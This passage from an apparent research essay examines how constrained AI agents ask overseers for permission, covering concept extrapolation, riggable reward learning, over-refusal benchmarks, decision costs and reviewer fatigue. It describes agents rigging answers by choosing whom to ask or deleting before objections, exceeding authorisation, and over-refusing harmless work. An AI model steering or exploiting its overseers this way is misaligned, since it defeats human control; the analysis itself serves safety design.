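$$\sum_i L_{\text{fit}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i).$$

The first term penalises errors on the labelled photographs. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the new photographs, which is zero when knowing one head's prediction does not help predict the other's. Rewarding opposite predictions would not work, because a head that always predicted the opposite of a background classifier would also rely on the background. The third term stops a head from giving every new photograph the same label.

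DivDis then finds the new photographs on which the heads' predictions differ most, such as a cow in a desert. A person labels these, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. In one test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a vehicle. In training, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Existing methods did no better than chance on new combinations, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy, and a single label was enough to choose the better head.

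Another test used photographs of water birds and land birds, with every training bird in its usual habitat. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time. Using the same procedure to choose between two independently trained networks gave only 36.0%. Asking a good question wasn't enough, because both ordinary networks had probably learned much the same thing. On tumour images from a hospital not in the training data, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative.

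It did worse on CelebA, a set of photographs of famous people. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. Another method reached 81.1% when researchers could tune it using labels for each group, but 40.6% without those labels.

A label that rules out one head can also leave more than one concept possible. In the earlier tank example, four concepts fit the training photographs. Suppose the two heads have learned "tank" and "cloudy", and a person labels a cloudy photograph of an empty wood as negative. DivDis keeps the "tank" head, but "tank and cloudy" also fits the label. A cautious agent would treat the head it kept as the best remaining candidate and keep looking for others.

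### Concept extrapolation with one extra bit

Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation also starts by generating several candidates for what a goal could mean. He told AXRP that his group wanted to extend the method from images to reinforcement learning. *CoinRun* (2023) describes such a test, using the game in which agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin.

The test compared a standard agent with one that used an "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", or ACE. The ACE agent kept learning, without rewards, in levels where the coin was elsewhere. It produced two candidate reward functions and used one bit of outside information to choose between them. It then went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in some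 training levels, which requires designers to know in advance that the coin might not be at the end of the level.

A "prudent" version of the agent didn't get the extra bit and maximised the average of the two candidates. When one candidate is a prohibition, averaging is a poor substitute for asking, though it may be sensible in a game. A large gain under one candidate can outweigh a violation under the other. In the same way, an agent planning with average rewards drove through lava.

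The images of digits and vehicles and the CoinRun levels each contain two features that their designers deliberately correlated. A real concept may have many more candidate features, and an agent can't ask about all of them. Armstrong is optimistic that a good model of the world will keep the list short. If a system learns from videos of happy people, the best-fitting hypothesis is that its goal concerns videos, but "people are happy" also explains the data far more naturally than share prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. If he is right, ruling out the video hypothesis could leave something close to the intended goal. He believes this strongly but says he has not proved it.

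### How far one answer should spread

Suppose the overseer tells the server agent to keep the network. The answer might apply only to that file, or to all networks trained on customer data. It might even redefine "customer record" to cover anything that preserves what a customer wrote, including some program caches that the agent has been deleting for months.

A learner's hypotheses usually determine how far a human's answer generalizes, without anyone noticing. In a version space, the answer applies to every case that the remaining hypotheses now agree on. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, it applies to cases within a chosen distance of the one the human answered. It generalizes furthest in DivDis, where a single label can select the classifier that the agent applies to everything.

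When applying a constraint, the agent should extend a human's "keep" answer to more cases than a "may delete" answer. A wrongly deleted network may be lost forever, whereas the company only pays for unneeded storage if a network is wrongly kept. The agent could therefore protect all similar networks after one "keep" but delete only the named network after one "may delete".

Asking the overseer for a reason can show how far their permission extends. If they say, "Delete it, we have the original tickets on tape," the permission covers other networks only if their training data are also on tape. If they say, "Delete it, nobody uses that model," they might have considered only the model's usefulness and not the customer data it preserves. The agent should then mention that data and ask again.

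The agent can also ask about a whole category. If it expects to find 200 networks and each question costs $50, asking about them individually costs $10,000, while a general ruling might take $400 of several people's time. But if the ruling allows deletion and one network in 1,000 is an exception, the expected loss is $200,000. Such a ruling saves money only if exceptions are rarer than about one in 21,000. A ruling that every network is protected would be much less dangerous, and the agent could still ask about very large ones.

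Sometimes people do want to redefine a concept. Armstrong's example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he considers a successful extension of a moral idea even though it went far beyond what its writers intended. A company might similarly decide that "customer record" should include trained networks. An agent could propose this and list the old permissions that would change, but if it adopted the new meaning after one answer about one file, it would be extrapolating again. Armstrong lists several ways to extend a concept, such as relying heavily on human feedback or starting from people's views about how their values should develop, but he says nobody yet knows which works best.

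### When an agent can steer the answers

An agent that benefits from a particular answer may try to get it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first answer is final. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*.

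They trained agents on a grid with a mother, a father, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Each step cost 0.1. They compared a standard agent with a "counterfactual" one, which treated what the mother would say as correct whether or not it asked her:

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its reward by the mother's standard | Counterfactual agent's reward |
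|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but its reward function doesn't change until it hears her, so it makes a pointless trip that is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. In the second row, it knows it would go to the stethoscope whatever the answer, so it avoids asking. The server agent could similarly seek out the storage manager, who always wants more space, or delete files before the legal team can object.

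Steering stops paying if the right reward function is a fact that the agent can discover but not change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*. If $h$ is everything that has happened and $\mu$ is a possible environment, this means that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The environment determines which reward function $R$ is right, and the agent's experience is only evidence about which environment it is in. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the company wants the network deleted. If it knows that a misleading description would always get the answer "delete it", that answer would leave its estimate at 50%, so it gains nothing by misleading anyone. This argument depends on the agent correctly modelling how its wording affects the answer.

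A weaker condition, called *unriggability*, requires only that the agent can't change the reward function it will learn *on average*. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn, like the pointless trip to the mother. But it can still cheat. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and rewards it if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions. Each is still equally likely, but the agent is now rewarded when the other side wins, so it can lose on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

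The counterfactual agent illustrates a general remedy for tampering. An agent that has to maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write in the envelope itself. The counterfactual agent instead has to maximise what somebody *would have* written had nobody switched it on, so it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

This remedy is hard to apply to referrals. Under the rule "delete nothing unless the overseer agrees", the overseer's "yes" creates the permission, so an agent that wants to delete something has a reason to get a "yes" by any means available. The company could instead allow any deletion the overseer would have agreed to after a full and neutral description. But the agent would then have to estimate a hypothetical answer, and asking was supposed to avoid that kind of extrapolation. The agent might also ignore the overseer's genuine change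 of mind.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must work out much more in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They can partly guard against rigging by deciding who answers, and what those people see, before the agent knows which answer would suit it.

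### Whether language-model agents ask

Language-model agents can phrase a question in ordinary words, so they may have less trouble asking good questions than deciding to ask. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write vaguer versions of 500 well-described software problems. A simulated user could answer the agents' questions from the full description. The agents went ahead without asking unless their instructions told them to interact.

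When the instructions required the agents to interact, they solved up to 74% more of the vague problems than they did without interaction. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were good at telling vague descriptions from complete ones, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer, and then searched for the same files.

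These models are now old, and the artificial descriptions left out more technical detail than real users' vague descriptions usually do. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 100 projects adapted from paid jobs on the freelance site Upwork. Each agent could ask a simulated client as many questions as it liked, but only before it started programming. GPT-6 Astra did best, producing working software for 67% of the projects.

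For two of the models, Li and colleagues also measured how much the answers helped:

| Model | No questions allowed | Agent asks the client | Agent receives all requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking helped a lot, but both agents stopped asking before they had learned everything they needed, although there was no limit on questions. Even when the client had fully explained an initially hidden requirement, the agents gave a wrong account of it in 2.8–6.4% of cases, depending on the model. The agents had been told to clarify important details, so the test doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted.

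*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) examines how precisely agents ask questions. Annotators remove or obscure three to five important pieces of information from each task. A simulated human supplies each piece only if the agent asks about it directly, so an agent can't pass just by asking whether there is anything else it should know.

In real use, at least one newer agent seems to ask questions without a special prompt from a researcher. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous.

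In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of the agent's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 11% to get approval before an action. These figures measure how often the agent asks, but not whether it asks at the right moments. Anthropic says that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may influence the results. Claude itself classified the reasons for the stops.

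### Missing information and missing permission

Most of these tests measure whether an agent notices that it lacks information, but an agent with a constraint must also notice when it lacks permission. The server agent can carry out the instruction "Delete this 200 GB file" without any more information, but the person who wrote it may not have considered the customer data in the network.

*DelegationBench* (2026) separates these cases. It gives a model a user's instruction and a proposed action, and the model must choose whether to act, ask for authorisation, request missing information or refuse. This tests the model's judgement about an action somebody else has described, and the model may behave differently halfway through its own task.

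*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents still exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of cases when they consulted the user before completing a task, compared with 21.6% when they didn't. This doesn't prove that consulting caused the difference, since agents may have consulted on different kinds of tasks. The paper also points out that safety tests which look only for harmful consequences miss such behaviour. For example, if the server agent deleted the network without permission and nobody ever needed it, such a test would count the deletion as safe.

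## What it costs to refuse or delay too often

An agent that never exceeds its authorisation can still waste money and time. The company may pay to store files that nobody needs, or work may stop for a day while the agent waits for permission that the overseer would have given in a second. Each request also interrupts the overseer. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how likely the action is to break the rule and how much harm a violation would do.

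### Acting, declining or asking

Engineers designing machines to read printed characters faced a similar choice in the 1950s. If a smudged character might be a 3 or an 8, the machine could guess or reject it. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, assigned costs to the consequences of each decision and minimised the expected total. In the simplest version, an error costs 1, a rejection costs $t$, and the machine should reject a character if the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds $t$.

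An agent with an overseer can act, decline, or ask. Let $p$ be the probability that the rule forbids an action, $H$ the harm if it does, $D$ the loss from declining an allowed action, and $q$ the loss from asking a question. If the overseer always answers correctly, the expected loss is $pH$ from acting, $(1-p)D$ from declining, and $q$ from asking.

Suppose the server agent is dealing with fairly unimportant files, so that $H$ is $1,000, $D$ is $20 and $q$ is $2. Acting is cheaper than asking when $1000p < 2$, which means $p$ is below 0.002. Declining is cheaper than asking when $20(1-p) < 2$, which means $p$ is above 0.9. Between these thresholds, the agent should ask.

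| Probability that the rule forbids the action | Cost of acting | Cost of declining | Cost of asking | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 | $19.98 | $2 | act |
| 1% | $10 | $19.80 | $2 | ask |
| 50% | $500 | $10 | $2 | ask |
| 95% | $950 | $1 | $2 | decline |

The lower threshold is $q/H$ and the upper one is $1 - q/D$. If the possible harm increases, the agent should therefore ask about more of the cases it would otherwise have acted on, but it has no reason to decline more often as long as it can ask. If it can't ask, it should decline whenever $p$ is above $D/(H+D)$, or about 2%. At $p = 5\%$, for example, it should decline, at an expected cost of $19, even though 95% of such actions are allowed.

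Delay is part of the cost of a question. With these numbers, asking is never worthwhile if it costs more than $19.61, because either acting or declining is then always cheaper. If each hour of waiting costs the company $6, a three-hour wait adds $18, so an agent that expects to wait that long shouldn't ask if the question's other costs exceed $1.61.

The rule also allows savings elsewhere to outweigh a violation. If the agent makes 1,000 deletions without asking, each with a $p$ of 0.19%, it should expect about two to be wrongful. The rule accepts these because asking 1,000 questions would be slightly worse. A company that means "never" has to set $H$ much higher or, as in the last section, treat the prohibition as a firm constraint.

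Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the error rate of an optimal system can be calculated from how often it rejects cases, because the cases closest to each threshold have about that level of risk. Suppose raising the lower threshold from 0.2% to 0.4% means the server agent asks 1,000 fewer questions. Each of those deletions had a 0.2–0.4% chance of breaking the rule, so the company should expect two to four more violations. The company can work this out without knowing which deletions were wrong, but only if the agent's probabilities are accurate.

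The agent's probability estimates will often be inaccurate in novel cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. The server agent could similarly use a lower threshold for asking about neural networks than about program caches. This would cost little, because underestimating $p$ is much more expensive than overestimating it. If $p$ is really 5% and the agent thinks it is 0.1%, it acts at an expected cost of $50 when a question would have cost $2. If $p$ is really 0.1% and the agent thinks it is 5%, it pays $2 for a question when acting would have had an expected cost of $1.

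### When stopping does harm

Some tasks are dangerous to abandon halfway. The formula leaves out this danger because it counts only the lost benefit of the action when an agent declines. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know when not to act. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Agents cancelled the flight, found no suitable alternative, and then told the user that the rebooking had failed. They were right not to book an unsuitable flight, but they should have checked for alternatives before cancelling.

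Suppose the server agent is moving a database between disks, and stopping halfway, even just to wait for an answer, does $50 of damage. Asking halfway then costs $52, so the agent should ask only if $p$ is above 5.2%, compared with 0.2% before. If $p$ is 3%, the agent should ask if it notices the doubt before starting, but finish the move if it notices halfway. If the rule is a firm constraint, the agent has to stop anyway, and the company bears the damage. The agent can often avoid this problem by looking for doubtful steps before it starts and leaving irreversible ones until last. For example, it could copy the database, check the copy, and only then delete the original.

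Omissions can also harm people when no task is under way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, requires Claude to give basic safety information or refer users to emergency services when a life is at risk. By default, a company that builds a product on Claude can't switch this off. A narrow set of permitted actions needs similar exceptions. For example, an agent that may not delete anything should still be able to warn somebody that the disk is nearly full.

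Askell and colleagues also write that the "null action" of pausing or stopping is rarely harmful, which is one reason they want Claude to comply when Anthropic tells it to stop. This seems right for most tasks, but when Anthropic tells Claude to stop, a person has made that decision and can consider what will happen next. An agent that stops on its own overnight may leave a half-finished job that nobody knows about.

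### Whether the cost grows with capability

A more inventive agent may lose more by keeping to precedent. If the server agent can only delete, compress and move files, the overseer has probably approved most of its useful options already. A more capable agent might see how to redesign the database to take up half the space, but nobody has approved anything like that, so it goes on compressing logs. Arbital's page on conservative concepts presents it as an advantage that a conservative agent might keep to familiar options even when large new areas of planning open up, though those areas probably contain good plans as well as dangerous ones.

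The loss depends on how much better the best new options are than the best approved ones. Suppose an agent has 100 approved options and becomes able to think of 900 more. If the values of all 1,000 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best approved option is worth about 0.990 on average and the best option overall about 0.999. The best option is new 90% of the time, but an agent that uses only approved options loses less than 1% of the value on average. The loss is much greater if a few options are far better than the rest. For example, if doubling the minimum value always leaves a quarter as many options, the best of 1,000 is typically about three times as valuable as the best of 100.

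One reply is that the potential harm grows too. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent whose builders tried to limit its side effects but left a loophole, so it plans to turn all matter within reach into pink-painted cars, including by taking stars apart for material. Taking stars apart has no precedent, so a conservative agent wouldn't do it automatically. A weaker agent wouldn't need this restriction, because it couldn't carry out such a plan.

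The agent can also flag its new options for the overseer instead of giving them up. Suppose the redesign would save $20,000 and has a 50% chance of breaking a rule. Declining it has an expected cost of $10,000, while asking might cost $5,000 if an expert needs a week to check the plan. The more valuable an option is, the more the company can afford to spend on checking it, and an approved redesign can serve as a precedent for similar ones. But a more inventive agent will also produce more proposals, and they may be harder to check, so caution creates more work for the overseer (the next section covers how much an overseer can handle).

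A more capable agent might need to ask fewer questions if it were also better at judging what people allow. That judgment may not improve without special training, because Liu and colleagues found that agents' ability to abstain was largely independent of their ability to solve tasks.

### Whether caution preserves old mistakes

Another objection is that an agent that follows precedent will repeat any mistakes in it. Suppose the overseer once mistakenly told the server agent to keep crash reports from a product the company no longer sells. The agent now estimates a 95% chance that the rule protects such reports, which is above the 90% threshold, so it keeps every new one without asking and never learns that the overseer's answer was wrong.

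A language model's own earlier refusals can also make it more cautious. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test that gave agents ordinary tasks after a history of up to 20 refusals. Without this history, two Llama models wrongly refused less than 1% of the tasks, but after 20 refusals they wrongly refused about 13% and 15%. The effect varied between models, and the rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed below 1%.

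The objection is more serious for moral concepts. An agent that kept to the original use of "all men are created equal", Armstrong's example in the last section, would have continued to deny women the vote. Askell and colleagues expect that parts of their current thinking will later look misguided or even deeply wrong, and they intend to keep revising the constitution.

The mistake about crash reports persists because the agent considers only one file at a time. If it expects 500 more reports and one answer would settle all of them, the 5% chance that it is allowed to delete them is worth $0.05 \times 500 \times \$20 = \$500$, so it should spend $2 on asking again. Random questions about familiar cases, like those in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, would help with the opposite mistake, where the agent keeps deleting something because the overseer wrongly gave it permission.

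Conservatism also restricts only what the agent does without asking, so people can still change the concept, and the agent can tell them when a precedent looks wrong. This doesn't help if nobody reviews the concept or if the overseers share the mistake. In those cases, an agent that extended the concept by its own judgement might do better, but it learned from the same people, so its corrections could also be wrong.

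### How often language models refuse harmless requests

Most tests of over-caution in language models measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), the first test designed to measure it was XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten prompts. Models refused safe requests that superficially resembled unsafe ones. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. OR-Bench later expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts and tested 32 models. Models with stronger safety alignment tended to refuse harmless prompts more often.

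Newer models have almost stopped making the mistakes that XSTest measures. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) evaluated six models in August 2026 on thousands of prompts from public tests. A response counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other developers agreed. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused. The first three tests contain requests that their creators considered harmless, and HarmBench contains harmful ones.

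| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 6.2% | 32.8% | 9.9% | 25.9% | 19.3% | 7.0% |
| FalseReject | 15.7% | 45.2% | 26.3% | 36.7% | 27.1% | 15.2% |
| HarmBench | 59.7% | 98.4% | 71.2% | 94.2% | 91.6% | 82.2% |

These rates don't measure how often models refuse harmless requests in everyday use, because the tests deliberately collect prompts that look dangerous. Developers have known about XSTest for years, so low scores on it are weak evidence that the wider problem has gone away. The table shows a trade-off, since Haiku 4.5 refused more harmful requests than any other model and, on the two harder tests, more harmless ones too.

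The figures for Opus 5 leave out requests that a separate classifier blocked before or while Opus 5 answered. The classifier stopped another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts and 13.0% of the FalseReject prompts, bringing the total refusal rates to 23.6% and 28.7%. It raised the HarmBench total to 94.3%. Across all the tests, the classifier caused about half of Opus 5's refusals. A user can't reverse a classifier block by explaining the request in a later message.

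Refusals can be much more common in specialised work. Weidener and colleagues, who work at a company that applies AI to scientific research, tested 19 models on protein-design tasks in May 2026. Each task had three versions, which differed mainly in whether the protein came from humans, a dangerous pathogen, or a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the harmless versions, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Most of the other models refused less than 7%.

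A high refusal rate didn't always mean a model was better at recognising danger. Claude Opus 4.5 refused all of the most sensitive versions but only 32.9% of the harmless ones, so Opus 4.7's extra refusals gained nothing on this test. Grok 4.20 separated the versions best, refusing 3.0% of the harmless ones and 81.7% of the most sensitive. But a low rate can mean a model accepts almost anything. Three models refused only about 1% of a separate set of prompts that explicitly asked for help with something harmful.

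Refusals also do more damage in automated research, where one refusal can stop a series of steps. If a model wrongly refused 3% of steps at random, about 26% of ten-step projects would stop before the end.

These tests differ from the server agent's problem. A chatbot that is unsure about a stranger's intentions often has nobody to ask except the stranger, who would claim to be harmless in any case. Asking therefore helps little, and the chatbot must either act or decline. An agent with a trusted overseer can ask the overseer instead of refusing, so high refusal rates in chat don't mean that such an agent must be equally over-cautious.

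*AgentAbstain* comes closer to the server agent's situation. It contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, and an agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask about the other. In one pair, two sources disagree about which version of a legal draft was approved. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. The models date from before summer 2026. Language models generated the tasks, but three people who checked a sample rated 94–98% of it as well designed.

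### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave in unclear cases, Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that being too cautious is as real a risk as being harmful. They don't want Claude to refuse reasonable requests because of very unlikely harms, or to check in more than necessary on simple tasks. But they do want it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and they say it shouldn't take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when asked to.

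When a company's instructions don't anticipate a situation, Claude should consider what the company would most plausibly want. If a company tells Claude to reply only in formal English and a user writes in French, the company may have wanted English specifically, or it may have wanted only formality and not thought about other languages. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude could reply formally in both languages. Claude would then be extrapolating from the company's instructions while choosing a reply that is reasonably acceptable on either reading.

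They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules often fail in unforeseen situations. They make exceptions where errors would do great harm, where judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation. For example, Claude should refuse to help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, even if the user is probably a vaccine researcher. Under the cost rule, $p$ is small, but $H$ is so large that declining is still better than acting.

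The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This resembles the value-of-information test from the last section. OpenAI's March 2026 post *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that models working as agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, including in August 2026, when it added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

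Under either policy, the server agent should probably ask before deleting the trained network, because the deletion is irreversible and depends on an assumption about what "customer record" means. But it should be able to name a temporary folder without asking. Anthropic is more explicit about the drawbacks of unnecessary questions, while OpenAI gives a clearer test for when a question is useful. Both policies rely on the model to notice that it is making an assumption, which is also the hardest part of the proposals in earlier sections.

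Both documents describe aims. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's Spec a "north star". Separate filters can widen the gap between these aims and the responses users get. Nearly all of the Anthropic models' refusals in *RefusalBench* gave the same general reason, which Weidener and colleagues consider consistent with a filter that uses a few standard refusals. If a filter blocks a researcher's harmless protein-design request, the researcher gets no help with it, even if the model's policy tells it to be helpful.

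## How many questions an overseer can answer, and how well

For the cost rule in the last section, we assumed an overseer who always answers correctly and costs $2 a question. Real overseers have limited hours and make mistakes, and in a novel case they may have to invent an answer because they don't already have one.

### A day's questions

Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each take 500 consequential actions a day and refer 1% of them to a human. That makes 1,000 questions a day. At five minutes each, answering them takes about 83 hours, which is a full day's work for ten or eleven people. One reviewer working eight hours can answer 96 questions, enough for a referral rate of about 0.1%.

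Even at that rate, the questions would wait a long time. If they arrive at random and some take much longer than others, queueing theory gives an average wait of $\rho/(1-\rho)$ times the average answering time, where $\rho$ is the share of the reviewer's time spent on questions. The average wait is about five minutes with 48 questions a day and about 75 minutes with 90. At the last section's $6 an hour, a 75-minute wait costs $7.50, far more than the $2 for the question itself.

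The query bounds in earlier sections limit how many questions one agent asks in total, but not how many reach the overseer in a short period. If the 200 agents learn separately, the overseer may have to answer the same question 200 times.

Some existing systems would produce more than 1,000 questions. OpenAI's programming agent Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and needs permission to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 720 needed permission. At that rate, the 200 agents would ask 7,200 questions a day, and a single reviewer would have four seconds for each.

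### Approval by habit

People who face this many requests tend to approve them. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. If 1% were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Override rates in medicine are hard to interpret for the same reason. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and doctors usually override the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%, but the share of overrides that experts considered appropriate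 ranged from 29.4% to 100%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) estimated that doctors override 90% of drug interaction warnings overall. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, estimated 79.8%, with inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90%.

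A researcher needs requests with known right answers to measure how careful people are. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

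Anthropic used this result to argue for replacing manual approval with its own classifier. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and people would probably be more careful with their own files at stake. But the commands were obviously dangerous, and even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six of them. A doubtful case, like deleting the trained network, should be easier to miss.

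The mix of questions may matter more than the overseer's total workload. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians who received about 1.3 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and a further 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference, and clinicians did not gradually stop responding to newly introduced reminders.

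These are comparisons between clinicians, so they don't prove that extra reminders caused the drop. If extra reminders did cause it, adding more could reduce the number a clinician accepts per visit. For example, if a clinician accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit, the rate would fall to 14% at four and 9.8% at five, so the number accepted per visit would fall from 0.60 to 0.56 and then 0.49.

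People also respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed some commands. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with "python".

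### What an inattentive overseer costs

If the overseer approves everything, the agent pays for the question and then acts anyway, so the expected cost of asking is $q + pH$. In the cost rule's example, a question costs $2, the harm is $1,000, and there is a 5% chance that the constraint forbids the action, so the expected cost is $52 for asking and $50 for acting without asking.

Most overseers catch something. If $c$ is the share of forbidden actions they refuse, and they approve everything that is allowed, asking costs

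$$q + p(1-c)H.$$

Declining an allowed action still costs $20, so the range in which the agent should ask depends heavily on $c$:

| Share of forbidden actions the overseer refuses | Ask if the probability that the rule forbids the action is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% and 90% |
| 89% (Anthropic's classifier) | 0.22% and 14% |
| 13.6% (the average tester) | 1.5% and 2.0% |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | never ask |

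Above each range, declining is better than asking. An agent with an inattentive overseer should therefore decline more often, even though it can ask.

A careless approval does more damage if the agent learns from it and applies it to other files. The theorems about asking for help don't rule this out, because they only compare the agent with its overseer.

A company can estimate $c$ by planting forbidden requests among real ones, as Anthropic's study did. This measures how well overseers catch violations that somebody has thought of, which may be a poor predictor of how well they handle novel cases.

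### Deference to the agent's suggestion

An agent usually asks permission for something it already proposes to do. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when there is evidence against it, can therefore influence the overseer's answer.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received correct suggestions. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they were free to ignore the suggestions. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

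Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave them reason to trust the rest. An overseer builds up the same kind of trust in an agent that has asked 50 sensible questions.

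*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, points out that people also defer more when a recommendation is harder to check. Explaining a recommendation doesn't reliably help, and can make people trust wrong recommendations more. This is a serious problem for novel cases, because an expert might need several hours to find out what the trained network preserves, but only a second to accept the agent's suggestion.

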